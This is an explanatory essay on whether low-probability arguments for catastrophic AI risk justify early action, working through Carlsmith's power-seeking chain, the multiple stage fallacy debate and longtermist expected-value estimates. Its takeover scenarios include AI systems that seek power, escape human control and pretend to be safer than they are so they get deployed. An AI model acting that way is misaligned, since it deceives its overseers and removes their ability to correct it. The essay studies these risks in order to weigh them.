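# Acting on low-probability, high-stakes arguments about catastrophic AI risk

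## The argument for early action and its premises

Advocates of early action on catastrophic AI risk argue that governments and companies should take precautions against a disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone can show that one is coming. The disasters they have in mind range up to human extinction, and the precautions range from safety research and tests on new models to restricting or slowing development. Most of their arguments are chain arguments, which reach a conclusion through several uncertain steps, each depending on the earlier ones. These arguments also rely on the premise that even a small chance of so great a loss justifies acting now. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recounts that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by 2023. That November, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

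People seldom state the whole argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to take apart what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had argued about AI. A typical chain had four to seven premises, and behind 76% of the conclusions at least one premise went unspoken. Written out, the argument for early action runs as follows:

1. A series of steps could lead from present AI development to catastrophe.
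2. The probability of the whole series is not negligible.
3. The loss would be enormous.
4. Acting now would lower the probability.
5. One should choose the act with the best expected value.

Therefore, one should act now.

The best-known detailed version of the first two premises is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It sets out a chain of six steps, all by 2070: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that would not, and still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that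 loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of all six steps at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. For the stakes, the usual reference is *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which argues that on many theories of value even "relatively small reductions in net existential risk have enormous expected value".

Strictly, the conclusion also requires that early action be the best option available. An act can lower the probability of an enormous loss and still not be the best option, because its drawbacks are too great or because waiting a year would work better. Advocates tend to settle this comparison by pointing to the size of the loss, since almost any drawback of acting seems small if the stakes are large enough.

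### The terms, with a house fire as the example

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A homeowner who is 99.9% confident that the house will survive the year has a credence of 0.1% that it will burn down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry describes how betting can make such a number concrete. Someone with a credence of 0.1% should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the fire happens. Having a credence doesn't require a long record of past fires, so people can have credences about events that have never occurred, though those credences may not be trustworthy.

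A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The chance that a house burns down this year is small, but it is large if the kitchen is already on fire. Carlsmith gives each step after the first a probability conditional on all the steps before it.

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300. An insurer might charge $400 to cover that risk and its own costs, so the homeowner loses money on average by buying the policy. Most homeowners still buy it, which is sensible because losing a house is far more than 750 times as bad for them as paying $400. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Decision theorists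 therefore usually weigh outcomes by "utility", a measure of how good or bad they are for the person choosing, or how strongly that person prefers them.

How much worse one outcome is than another can affect which choice is best, even when the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry on expected utility shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. In the AI case, agreeing that extinction is the worst outcome is therefore not enough to establish the conclusion, and the third premise must specify how much worse it is.

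Fire insurance is also an imperfect analogy because it pays out after a fire but does nothing to prevent one, and human extinction would leave no one to compensate. Early action on AI is meant to reduce the risk itself, as rewiring a house reduces the risk of fire.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A disaster does not count, however severe, if humanity can later recover. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the difference in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5% but the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at one in a thousand. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will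 run down, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it comes early.

Classic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is whichever produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone equally. On this view, a firefighter who can reach only one of two burning houses should go where more lives are at stake, even if a friend is in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry breaks the doctrine into eleven claims and notes that a person could consistently accept some and reject others. One of the eleven is that an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences rather than its likely ones, so choosing by expected value, the fifth premise, is not part of the classic doctrine. Nor does expected utility theory require utilitarianism, since it leaves open what is worth wanting. A parent who would die to save a child can follow it.

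A warning can be a false alarm (a false positive), or a real danger can go undetected (a false negative). Institutions balance the two errors according to how much harm each does. Price, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, contrasts emergency rooms, which treat many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid sending a real one home, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He thinks AI risk calls for the emergency room's approach. On this view, the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss the danger.

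His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. A needless delay would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew.

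*Challenger* is a convenient case, though, because a false alarm would have done little harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Price on the burden of proof. It argues that an unprecedented level of policy concern requires a correspondingly strong argument, and it disputes that recent versions of the power-seeking argument are strong enough. Part of the conflict disappears once we specify the action being considered. Price is setting the bar for taking a danger seriously, and an inquiry or a round of safety tests does little harm if the danger turns out to be unreal. A ban on releasing AI models openly demands a much greater sacrifice, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that a government could justify that sacrifice to those who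 bear it by pointing to a speculative future risk. The emergency room is therefore a good model for decisions about inquiries and tests, but there is a reasonable case for treating a ban more like a courtroom decision.

### Three probabilities that public debate runs together

Someone who says there is "a 10% risk from AI" usually means that the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Published estimates of this probability range from about 0.1% or less to well over 10%, so anyone who calls it low without argument is taking a side in a dispute.

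The difference an act makes is the amount by which it changes the probability of catastrophe, and this is separate from the probability itself. If rewiring a $300,000 house halves a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing it to fire, the rewiring saves $150 a year in expected losses. A law that cut the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% would make a difference of one in ten thousand, and the law's expected benefit should be calculated from that number, not from the 10%. On these premises, someone who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely but that no available measure would help has no reason to support any of them, while someone who thinks it is 1% likely and that a cheap testing rule would halve that chance has a strong reason to support the rule. A rule can also raise the probability of catastrophe, for instance if it binds careful developers and lets careless ones take the lead.

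Estimates of the danger do not establish the fourth premise, so an advocate who moves directly from "the risk is 10%" to "this bill is worth passing" has skipped it. Carlsmith explicitly leaves aside which interventions are available and how well they work, and after giving his total he calls what to do about it "a further question".

Then there is the probability that the argument itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report's authors have really estimated is the probability of the catastrophe *given that their reasoning contains no serious flaw*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability a reader wants is then

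P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose the reasoning looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and suppose that if there is a flaw the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. One in a thousand is probably generous, too. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model on which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers never reach that point.

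Doubt about an argument can, in general, raise or lower the estimate it produces. But when the estimate is one in a billion, doubt raises it, because practically any other value is higher. Doubt likewise lowers an estimate that is close to certainty.

AI estimates mostly sit between these extremes, where the formula changes them less. Suppose a reader accepts that Carlsmith's reasoning, if sound, gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, but thinks it as likely as not that the reasoning has a serious flaw, in which case they would put the chance at 1%. The formula gives 5.5%, so even very heavy doubt only roughly halves the estimate. To reach one in a million, this reader would have to be almost sure both that the argument fails and that nothing else would lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith himself says that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all of his premises being true, so on his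 own view the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. A critic who finds a flaw in his argument has therefore weakened the case for believing in the danger but has not shown that the danger is negligible. The critic can fairly reply that the 1% in this example is arbitrary. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can be used to work out how likely the model itself is to be wrong, so any estimate that allows for such error must be partly a guess.

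### Accepting some premises without the others

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the danger very seriously but still rejects a long delay in building advanced AI. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Superintelligence might prevent many of the deaths that people now alive otherwise face, so for them "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". This argument challenges the comparison of harms but not the first two premises, because each year of delay would include deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he warns that a full judgment on timing would have to include other important factors. The mathematician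 Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper "abhorrent".

Other people reject different premises. One can accept that the danger is real but think nothing anyone could do today would reduce it. One can also reject the rule of choosing by expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges to that rule: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The first is close to the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff seems to oblige a person to do something absurd.

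Support for early action does not require utilitarianism. Shulman and Thornley base their argument on the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to ordinary policy, which still relies on expected value, and they count only people alive today. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter.

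Some versions of the argument drop both. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an essay in which Alex Flint argues in four steps: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically been dangerous, uncoordinated development for profit makes matters worse, and prudence therefore calls for precaution. None of these steps involves multiplying a probability by the size of the stakes. Price's appeal to ordinary safety practice is similar. Without the arithmetic, however, these arguments leave unclear how much precaution is enough, which anyone setting a budget has to decide.

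Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements from which the others followed. Causal claims made up 40% of these, forecasts 26%, and value judgements only 11%. For example, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled indefinitely, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a failure could be corrected afterwards. The sample was limited to guests on one podcast. Language models classified the disagreements, which matters most for values because speakers left those unstated more often than anything else. Still, the pattern suggests that most of the disagreement is about the chain of steps leading to catastrophe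 and how likely it is to be completed.

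## How probable is the end of a long chain of reasoning?

The probability that every step in a chain comes true is the product of the steps' probabilities, each taken as conditional on the steps before it. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of a kitchen fire this year, a kitchen fire has a 20% chance of spreading to the other rooms, and a fire that has spread has a 50% chance of destroying the house. The chance of losing the house this way is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one in a thousand. The 20% has to be conditional on a kitchen fire. If the other rooms can only catch fire from the kitchen, their overall chance of burning this year is 0.2%, and using that instead of 20% would make the answer a hundred times too low.

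### Carlsmith's six numbers

In 2021 Carlsmith applied the rule to his six steps:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Power-seeking systems are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
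| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six steps is improbable alone, but their product is about one in twenty. The 20% chance that incentives are weak comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools, with no overall plans of their own, could do the same work. Carlsmith was torn on whether dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. Companies have good reasons not to release something that might act against people, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, and competition might push companies into releasing systems they know to be risky. He expected smaller incidents to come first, so reaching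 a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, also requires people to have responded inadequately to those incidents. He saw a very large gap between damage on that scale and humanity's permanent loss of control.

He was unsure of the result. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit his premises. His low inputs gave a total of about 1% and his high inputs about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new figures for the individual steps.

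Two people who disagree only modestly about each of six steps can end up far apart on the conclusion. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six figures is about 61%. If every step had a probability of 70%, the conclusion would have a probability of 12%. At 80% per step it would be 26%, and at 90% it would be 53%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage and about a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. Trump won the nomination.

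Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, assigns each a probability, and gets a misleadingly small number by multiplying the probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks three errors are usually responsible.

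One mistake is failing to update the probabilities of later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Even a forecaster who knows that the probabilities should be conditional finds it hard to imagine how much a surprise would change their mind. In August 2015, the idea of Trump winning the early primaries seemed strange. A forecaster who took it seriously would have concluded that if he won them, he must be a much stronger candidate than he looked, and so would be likely to get through the remaining stages too.

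People also treat optional steps as required. The Arbital web article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth.

Finally, people are reluctant to give probabilities near 1. The market price in March 2016 implied roughly a 90% chance at one of the remaining stages and an 80% chance at the other, which would have sounded overconfident from a pundit. But someone who never gives a step more than 80% cannot give a ten-step chain more than an 11% chance. For the chain to have a 50% chance, its steps have to average about 93%.

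One surprising nomination is weak evidence against a method, and Yudkowsky grants that a low forecast in August 2015 might have been reasonable. By March, market prices also reflected seven months of other news, so mistakes in Silver's conditional probabilities can explain only part of the gap between 25% and 75%.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares made this criticism of the 5% estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If someone tries to seem reasonably unsure about each of *n* steps, he argues, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had included a three-step version in an appendix, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%. Soares noted that 5% lies between 1.5% and 12.5%, and worried that the format was producing the answer. His own figures for the three-step version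 were 85%, 95% and 95%, giving a 77% chance of catastrophe, but he got 69% for the six-step version. He took the difference as a sign that he too was failing to raise his later numbers far enough.

But those two totals suggest that format is the smaller part of the disagreement. Going from three steps to six moved Soares's answer by eight points, while he and Carlsmith are about seventy points apart. Much of that gap comes from different expectations about what will happen. Soares expects AI to pass quickly from harmless to overwhelmingly dangerous, with little chance of a trillion-dollar accident in between. He also thinks governments would waste the warning if such an accident did occur, and cites their response to the coronavirus pandemic.

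Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by restating his argument in terms of survival, asking how likely each step was to *fail*. This gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this is no check at all, because one failed step is enough for survival, so listing many steps raises the estimate of survival just as it lowers the estimate of catastrophe. He suggested writing a chain for survival too. Suppose humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With Soares's illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three, for instance if AI came sooner but turned out to be easy to control. Soares's survival chain thus treats optional steps as required, one of the errors Yudkowsky warns about.

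### Whether the method or its users are at fault

The chain rule is a theorem, so any fallacy must lie in how people use it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method on roughly these grounds. He had estimated the probability that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and left out alternative routes because he thought them far less likely than the main one. He admits one mistake, which he later fixed. His first version had so many catch-all entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

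Kaufman adds that people often use the same method to predict how many potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and that it does much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can count how many customers drop out at each step and correct its figures, which nobody can do for cryonics or an AI catastrophe.

It is also hard to condition each probability properly on the earlier steps. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful. That reason would also improve the odds at nearly every later step, and it is difficult to account for it throughout a list of thirty or so probabilities.

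In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and, soon afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of those events. He thinks doing this well means dividing an argument where its real uncertainties lie, and making any common cause of several steps a step of its own. He sees little connection between how hard AI is to make safe, how soon it arrives and how well society responds, so he thinks people can reasonably be uncertain about each separately.

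Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. He had put the probability of complete loss of control at 40% in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. He told Soares that this might be too low and that he was considering revising it. Raising it to 70% would increase the total from 5% to 9%. He was less worried about having left out routes to catastrophe. He doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI, and if he is right, including them would less than double the estimate.

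The number of steps in an argument doesn't by itself show that its probability estimate is too low. A critic has to identify a step that deserves a higher probability or a route to the same outcome that the list leaves out. Recalculating the estimate then shows how much the correction matters.

### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it with a chain of his own. He listed five things that could prevent misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, from killing or disempowering everyone. Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed:

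- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- More sophisticated methods make them safe (70%).
- Alarming near-misses lead people to shut them down (60%).
- The AI is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

The blogger answered the charge of a multiple stage fallacy in advance, saying he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. He also distinguished his case from Silver's. Once Trump had passed the first three stages, he was very likely to pass the rest, but the blogger thinks it far from guaranteed that everyone dies even if AI is misaligned and no near-misses occur.

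Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate still contains all three of Yudkowsky's errors. He particularly objects to the blogger's appeal to an "outside view on each step", which means judging every step by how uncertain such claims generally are. Harms imagines someone dividing the next century into years and estimating the chance that humanity survives superintelligence in each one. A 99% chance of surviving 2093 sounds reasonable to someone who knows nothing about that year, but a hundred such estimates multiplied together imply a 63% chance of extinction. Assigning generic probabilities to each step can therefore make a catastrophe look far too likely or far too unlikely, depending on whether survival or catastrophe requires every step to hold.

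The two 70% figures are probably the weakest part of the estimate. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than the blogger expected, so the more sophisticated methods are less likely to work. A world that has failed at both may also respond badly to near-misses. If the chance that better methods succeed is 40% instead of 70%, and the chance of a shutdown is 30% instead of 60%, the total becomes 9% with the other three numbers unchanged. These replacements are only illustrative. The blogger could defend his original numbers, but he would have to explain why the failures are so weakly related.

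Harms also lists routes to disaster that the chain leaves out. People might use an obedient AI to commit mass murder, a single rogue system might succeed even if most others are safe, or humans might gradually lose influence to AI without any takeover. The blogger had considered misuse and gave it a separate probability of about 8%, so his 2.6% doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe. Comparing it with someone else's estimate of all AI catastrophes would make him seem more optimistic than he is.

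He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring either. He says, in a passage Harms quotes with approval, that people are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and that the world should do far more to prevent it.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive risks

A risk is conjunctive if several things must all happen before the harm occurs, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. Carlsmith's scenario is conjunctive, but the danger from AI as a whole is at least partly disjunctive, since misuse could cause a catastrophe even if no system ever sought power for itself.

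If the routes to a disaster are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If five independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 23%. That chance would be 5% if the same conditions decided all five, so that they always happened together, and 25% if no two could happen together. Counting routes is therefore as unreliable as counting steps unless one also considers how they are related.

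Experiments suggest that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), people chose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw, although that has a 48% chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed these results to people starting from the chance of success on one draw, 90% or 10%, and not adjusting far enough.

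Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a more extreme error. In 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension has to happen in either case. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

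A detailed story of an AI takeover may therefore seem likelier than it is, especially if the storyteller gives a plausible reason for each turn. Bentham's Bulldog made a similar point in his own defence, saying people often forget to multiply at all. But a danger that could come about in many vaguely imagined ways may seem less likely than it is, and a safety plan that requires many things to go right may seem likelier to succeed than it is. People make these mistakes when they judge the whole thing at once. Writing out the steps helps to correct them, but it also makes the multiple stage fallacy possible. The marble experiments used known odds and independent draws, so we can't infer from them how large either error is in judgements about AI.

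### When a step comes true

Once a step has happened, its probability is 1 and it no longer lowers the total. If the AI systems that Carlsmith described are now feasible, his total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If there are also strong incentives to build them, it rises to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Carlsmith's definition requires systems that beat the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans with a reasonably accurate understanding of how power works. Readers who think that existing systems meet this definition, and who accept all his other figures from 2021, would therefore start from about 10%.

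They should then reconsider the other figures. In 2021 the figures for the later steps had to cover every way advanced AI might arrive before 2070, and every date on which it might. If it arrives early, there is less time to learn how to make it safe and there are more years before 2070 in which things can go wrong. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind came after 2070.

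The estimate can also be revised down. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems and gathering evidence about the real problem. If those systems turned out to be easy to control, his 40% probability that safe ones would be difficult to build should fall. If it fell to 20%, the overall probability would return to 5% even if the first two steps were certain. Incidents such as those of 2026 can raise the probability of harmful power-seeking or, if people respond to them well, lower the probability that it would grow out of control.

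### Errors in the argument itself

Every calculation so far has assumed that the argument has the right structure. In the example from Ord and colleagues, allowing for a flaw in the argument raised the estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in a million. That result depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is wrong. If that chance is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a flaw is still 1 in 1,000, the total is about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change the answer. Finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion would help much more, because both arguments would have to be wrong at once.

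Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by asking whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Calculation errors are common even where people try hard to avoid them. Hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones.

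Carlsmith's multiplication is easy to check, so the serious doubts about his estimate concern the theory and the model. He told Soares there was some probability that the whole picture of AI systems as rational agents pursuing goals was "misguided somehow". A second argument based on that picture would not be independent of his, so it would do little to reduce this doubt.

Doubt of this kind can raise a mid-range estimate as well as lower it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's framework is wrong, and that if it is, the probability of catastrophe is 15% because the framework left out important dangers. His estimate then rises from 5% to 8%. With the same two figures, a pessimist's estimate of 95% falls to 71%.

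Readers may also subtract the same doubt twice. Carlsmith wrote that his scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it. He had tried, roughly, to allow for both in his numbers. A reader who lowers his 5% because speculative forecasts usually fail may be repeating a correction that Carlsmith already made.

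### Averaging over uncertain numbers

Even someone who accepts Carlsmith's steps may be unsure what probability to give each one. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates (2022) replaced the single figures in Carlsmith's model with the range of answers people gave in a survey. His headline result was a risk of about 1.6%.

Using a range of probabilities for each step, instead of a single best guess, can lower the median estimate for the whole chain. Suppose a chain has two steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and we think the two values equally likely. A best guess of 50% for each step gives an overall probability of 25%. The four possible combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is still 25%, but their median is 9%.

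Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one, we convert each probability into odds, multiply the odds, take the nth root, where n is the number of odds, and convert the result back into a probability. Very low probabilities lower this average much more than they lower an ordinary one. In the two-step example it is 12.5%, half the ordinary average.

If the range represents one person's uncertainty, the ordinary average is the right one to use. Some forecasters use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. But one person who thinks the four combinations equally likely should bet as though the chance were 25%, and use 25% when calculating an expected value. When the inputs are independent, the ordinary average of the products always equals the product of the averages, however wide the ranges are. So being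 unsure about Carlsmith's six figures is not in itself a reason to go below 5%.

Uncertainty about the steps can be a reason to put the total probability above the product of their average probabilities, if the steps tend to be high or low together. Suppose that two steps are equally likely to be both at 10% or both at 90%. The total is then either 1% or 81%, which averages 41%, while multiplying the two averages of 50% gives only 25%. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges and warned that this missed some correlations. Such correlations are plausible here because a person who thinks AI companies are reckless will probably give high numbers to several steps.

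Bates's figure is more useful as a description of a typical combination of answers than as the probability to act on. In the original two-step example, the combination that gives 81% has only a one-in-four chance of being the true one, but it contributes 81% of the average risk.

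## What expected-value and utilitarian reasoning recommend

Expected-value reasoning supplies a simple test for any precaution. Write D for the difference the precaution makes to the probability of catastrophe, L for the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C for what the precaution costs. It is worth taking if

D × L > C.

On expected value, rewiring that saves a homeowner $150 a year in expected fire losses is worth buying at $100 a year but not at $200. The probability of catastrophe matters only as an upper limit on how much a policy can reduce it. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% estimate can credit a policy with a reduction of at most five percentage points.

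The test's recommendation depends heavily on who counts towards the loss, L. A utilitarian counts everyone who would otherwise have lived, however far in the future. A government agency mostly counts its own citizens, which on some estimates makes L more than a trillion times smaller.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could produce the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. He then supposes this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would therefore save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Bostrom instead gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. In a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader tried to repeat the calculation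 and could not get his figure. The argument depends so little on the exact numbers that this error, a factor of ten billion, does not change what anyone should do.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) points out that expected-value reasoning favours a project with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of success over doing enormous good today. Whether chances that small should count in full is a separate question.

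In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use less extreme numbers. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, but they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species. They compare each way of reducing extinction risk with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

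For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The difference made is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Their results, in expected lives saved per $100, are:

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
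| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

AI work beats malaria nets in every column. But the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is a judgement, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They argue that only extreme assumptions would reverse the result. AI work would fall behind nets if the future held 10¹⁴ lives, the risk was 0.001%, and $1 billion removed 0.001% of that risk. They find this combination unreasonable but grant that others disagree.

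Their calculation also relies on several moral premises. One is that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everyone's life, so adding happy people makes the world better. Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are not worse off. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but the missing future generations would add nothing to the loss. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI is a special case, because an AI that took over, or a dictator using one, might fill the future with a vast population of digital minds. If those minds can fare well or badly, preventing the takeover improves the lives of beings who would exist in some form either way. This reply fails if AI kills everyone and leaves no conscious successors.

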